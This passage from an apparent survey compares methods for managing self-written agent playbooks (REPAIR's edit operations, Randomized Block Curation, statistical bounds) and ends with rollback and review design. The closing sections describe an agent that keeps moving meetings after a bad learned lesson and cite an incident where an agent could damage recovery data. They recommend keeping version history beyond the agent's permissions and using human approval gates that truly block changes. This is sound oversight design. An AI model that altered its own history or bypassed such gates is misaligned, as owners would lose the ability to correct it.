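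The TRACE result is the most relevant to keeping separate playbooks. RIZZ gained 16.4 points on C-STANCE, which asks for the position that a Chinese text takes on a topic, and it sent all 800 examples of that task to one branch. But RIZZ differs from the other systems in several ways, including its length limit and its check on what to store, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separation contributes. The consolidation study gives better evidence for separation, because memories improved when the model condensed each type of ALFWorld task separately.

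### Merging, deleting and remembering failures

A playbook for a single kind of task can also grow too long. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked an ACE playbook that could grow but not shrink over 1,000 training steps on FiNER. Validation accuracy peaked at 57.0% after 150 steps and fell to 6.9% by the end, when the playbook had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. In 72% of the final samples, the agent gave no answer that software could extract. The researchers attribute the decline to irrelevant and competing rules, but their model, Qwen3-4B, is small and may also struggle with any prompt that long.

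Their system, REPAIR, is part of a tutoring project for Vietnamese schools and adds several operations to ACE:

- **Updating** rewrites an entry but keeps its identifier and counters.
- **Merging** combines entries whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.90, if the Curator judges them redundant.
- **Deleting** applies only to entries with at least four more harmful tags than helpful ones, and the Curator has to state a reason.
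- **Pruning** removes entries that have no tags, after every 50 training tasks.
- **Failure memory** stores a failed attempt only if a checker, not a language model, confirms that it was wrong. The Reflector sees up to five related failures when it diagnoses a new one.

The failure memory addresses repeated mistakes. In a run of 500 Formula tasks, 115 of the 142 confirmed failures resembled at least one later failure when compared by embedding, so writing a lesson after a mistake often didn't prevent a similar one.

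The table gives the percentage of correct answers on FiNER and Formula. For AppWorld, it gives the average of task and scenario completion on the normal and challenge sets.

| Version | FiNER | Formula | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, adding only | 53.6 | 70.0 | 9.3 |
| With updating | 56.0 | 76.0 | 10.8 |
| With merging | 60.0 | 78.0 | 11.3 |
| With deleting and pruning | 59.5 | 73.0 | 14.3 |
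| With all four operations | 54.0 | 74.0 | 11.8 |
| With failure memory only | 57.9 | 78.0 | 11.4 |
| With everything | 59.7 | 80.5 | 16.3 |

Every other version beat the add-only version on all three measures. But combining all four operations did worse than the best single operation on each benchmark. More freedom to edit may give a small model more chances to damage good entries, which would fit the harm from in-place rewriting in the consolidation study. The difference could also be due to chance, because the results have no error bars and playbooks can vary a great deal between growth runs.

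The comparison also omits the agent's score with the starting playbook, so it can't show whether any version was better than leaving the playbook unchanged. The researchers switched off ACE's merging of near-duplicates, which made the baseline weaker than ACE can be.

Deletion still depends on the Reflector's tags, so REPAIR would have kept the faulty AppWorld rule about always giving an answer.

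REPAIR can also enforce a token budget. If an update makes the playbook too long, the Curator tries to shorten it, and the software restores the previous version if that fails. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test how the budget affects performance, because they turned it off in their experiments to keep it from interfering with the comparison of operations.

### Choosing which playbook to serve

Randomized Block Curation (RBC), the method that Pham and colleagues propose, controls what the agent reads and leaves the writing process unchanged. It starts with three playbooks grown from the same tasks in different orders, and with the estimated effect of each block of lessons from the randomized experiment on practice tasks. It then selects a text in five steps:

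1. For each playbook, discard every block whose estimated effect is zero or negative.
2. Add lessons from the remaining blocks, starting with the block that helps most, up to 40% of the playbook's original length. If no block helps, the result is an empty playbook.
3. Collect seven candidates: the three shortened playbooks, the three whole ones, and no playbook.
4. Run the agent with each candidate on fresh practice episodes.
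5. Serve the candidate with the highest average score.

The whole playbooks remain candidates because some lessons may work only in combination. In the worst ACE setting, Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld with pass-or-fail feedback, all three whole playbooks severely hurt performance. The shortened versions scored 81.0, 70.2 and 77.6, compared with 78.4 for the agent with no playbook. The best version kept only 8% of the original text. RBC chose the version that scored 77.6, so it avoided nearly all of the harm but did not improve on the agent alone.

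The table shows average success over the 11 ACE settings, the eight Dynamic Cheatsheet settings and all 19.

| What the agent reads | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Whole playbook | 51.2 | 61.3 | 55.5 |
| Playbook cut by the agent's own tags or counts | 50.9 | 57.7 | 53.8 |
| Playbook cut by measured effects | 61.9 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Best of three whole playbooks or none | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.4 |
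| RBC, best of all seven candidates | 67.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |

RBC averaged 11.4 points more than the whole playbooks, but choosing the best whole playbook or none gained 10.9 of those points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from growing several playbooks and testing them. The remaining half point depends heavily on two ACE settings, where RBC beat that selection method by 5.8 and 4.5 points. The two methods chose the same text in 12 of the 19 settings.

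Cutting parts of a playbook based on their measured effects is more useful when the owner has only one playbook or when playbooks grow long. In an experiment with nine settings and up to ten passes over the training tasks, ACE agents averaged 56.3 with no playbook, 67.7 with the best choice of a whole playbook or none, and 70.8 with RBC.

In a pilot on four settings, selecting from the combined lessons of all three playbooks worked less well than choosing the best whole playbook or none, averaging 41.1 compared with 45.2. Pham and colleagues suggest that a playbook's value can depend on keeping its lessons together.

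Selection requires a lot of computation. Averaged over the ACE settings, growing one playbook took 227 million tokens, growing three and choosing the best whole one took 814 million, and RBC took 1,162 million. RBC's shorter texts then used about 28,000 fewer tokens per task than the best whole playbook, so the savings would offset the extra 348 million tokens after about 12,400 tasks if caching is ignored.

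An owner could also spend the money on more growth runs and pick the best whole playbook. Picking the best of five averaged 66.8 on ACE, close to RBC's 67.2 with three. RBC with two playbooks cost slightly less than picking the best of three and scored almost the same, 65.7 against 66.1. If the owner doesn't mind a longer prompt, picking the best playbook is simpler than RBC and does about as well for the same cost.

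### How much the guarantee protects

RBC's candidates include using no playbook, so Pham and colleagues can prove a limit on how much worse its choice can be than using none. Let C be the number of candidates, n the number of practice episodes per candidate, and δ the accepted probability of error. The proof has three steps.

1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that a candidate's measured score differs from its true score by more than ε. For scores between 0 and 1, that chance is at most 2exp(−2nε²).
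2. The chance that this happens to any of the C candidates is at most 2C exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives ε = √( ln(2C/δ) / (2n) ).
3. If every measurement is within ε, the winner's true score is at most ε below its measured score, and any other candidate's true score is at most ε above its own. Since the winner has the highest measured score, its true score is at most 2ε below that of any other candidate.

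With seven candidates, 150 episodes each and a 5% chance of error, the margin is

2ε = 2√( ln(280) / 300 ) ≈ 0.274

or about 27 points. If the agent succeeds on 54% of tasks without a playbook, the guarantee would allow a choice that succeeds on only 27%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 4,500 episodes per candidate, or more than 31,000 in total.

The bound is loose because it must cover the worst case. The ordinary standard error of the difference between two candidates is at most about six points with 150 episodes each. With ACE, RBC's choice scored within half a point of the best candidate on the evaluation tasks in seven of the 11 settings, and it never scored more than 0.8 points below using no playbook. But the guarantee covers only tasks like the practice tasks. With Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, RBC's choice scored 7.1 points below using no playbook for Gemma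 and 4.5 points below for the 9B model.

### Undoing a bad update

Some bad lessons will pass every check. Suppose the calendar agent's manager finds out in June that the agent has been moving one-to-one meetings since an update in April. Restoring the March version removes the entry responsible, but also every good lesson added since then. Deleting only that entry keeps the good lessons, but also keeps any lessons based on the bad one, such as how to apologise to colleagues whose meetings the agent moved. Neither option reverses the changes the agent has already made to people's calendars.

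The choice is easier if each entry records the episodes behind it and the playbook version in use at the time. The owner can then find the lessons that came from affected attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends a design with two layers. One program adds every observation to a record whose existing entries cannot be changed. Another reads the record and writes the lessons, noting where each came from and which version of the procedure produced it. If the procedure changes, the software rebuilds the lessons from the record.

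The evidence for rebuilding is indirect. In the consolidation study, memories written in one pass did better than streamed ones, and Kwon's tests showed that models could correct an error when the original facts were still available. But rebuilding is also a new growth run, so the new playbook could turn out much worse than the old one and needs testing before use. Rebuilding can also repeat the original fault if the cause is in the raw record. If the record contains only high customer ratings for late refunds, the new playbook will probably recommend late refunds again.

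Some of the evidence for keeping old versions comes from the Atari experiments of Guo and colleagues, where being able to return to an earlier program produced most of the improvement in one small comparison. Old versions are only useful if the agent can't damage them. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the recovery data, and points out that a warning in the prompt does not reduce what an agent is able to do. The version history should therefore be stored where the agent has no permission to change it. A rollback also has to restore the numbering of entries, as REPAIR's does, or later tags could be attached to the wrong lesson.

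Human review works as a control only if a rejection stops the change. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where a change can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where software blocks the change. In a playbook with an effective gate, a proposed entry stays out of the prompt until someone approves it. Test results should also apply only to the exact version tested, so an entry edited after approval needs another check.

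Few owners will have time to approve every minor lesson the agent saves, such as one about time zones. They could let it save advice on how to do permitted tasks and review only entries that lead to a new kind of action, such as moving meetings, paying refunds or contacting someone outside the company. Before relying on a memory product, an owner can check whether it shows the stored text, can hold new entries for approval, and keeps earlier versions that the agent cannot edit.
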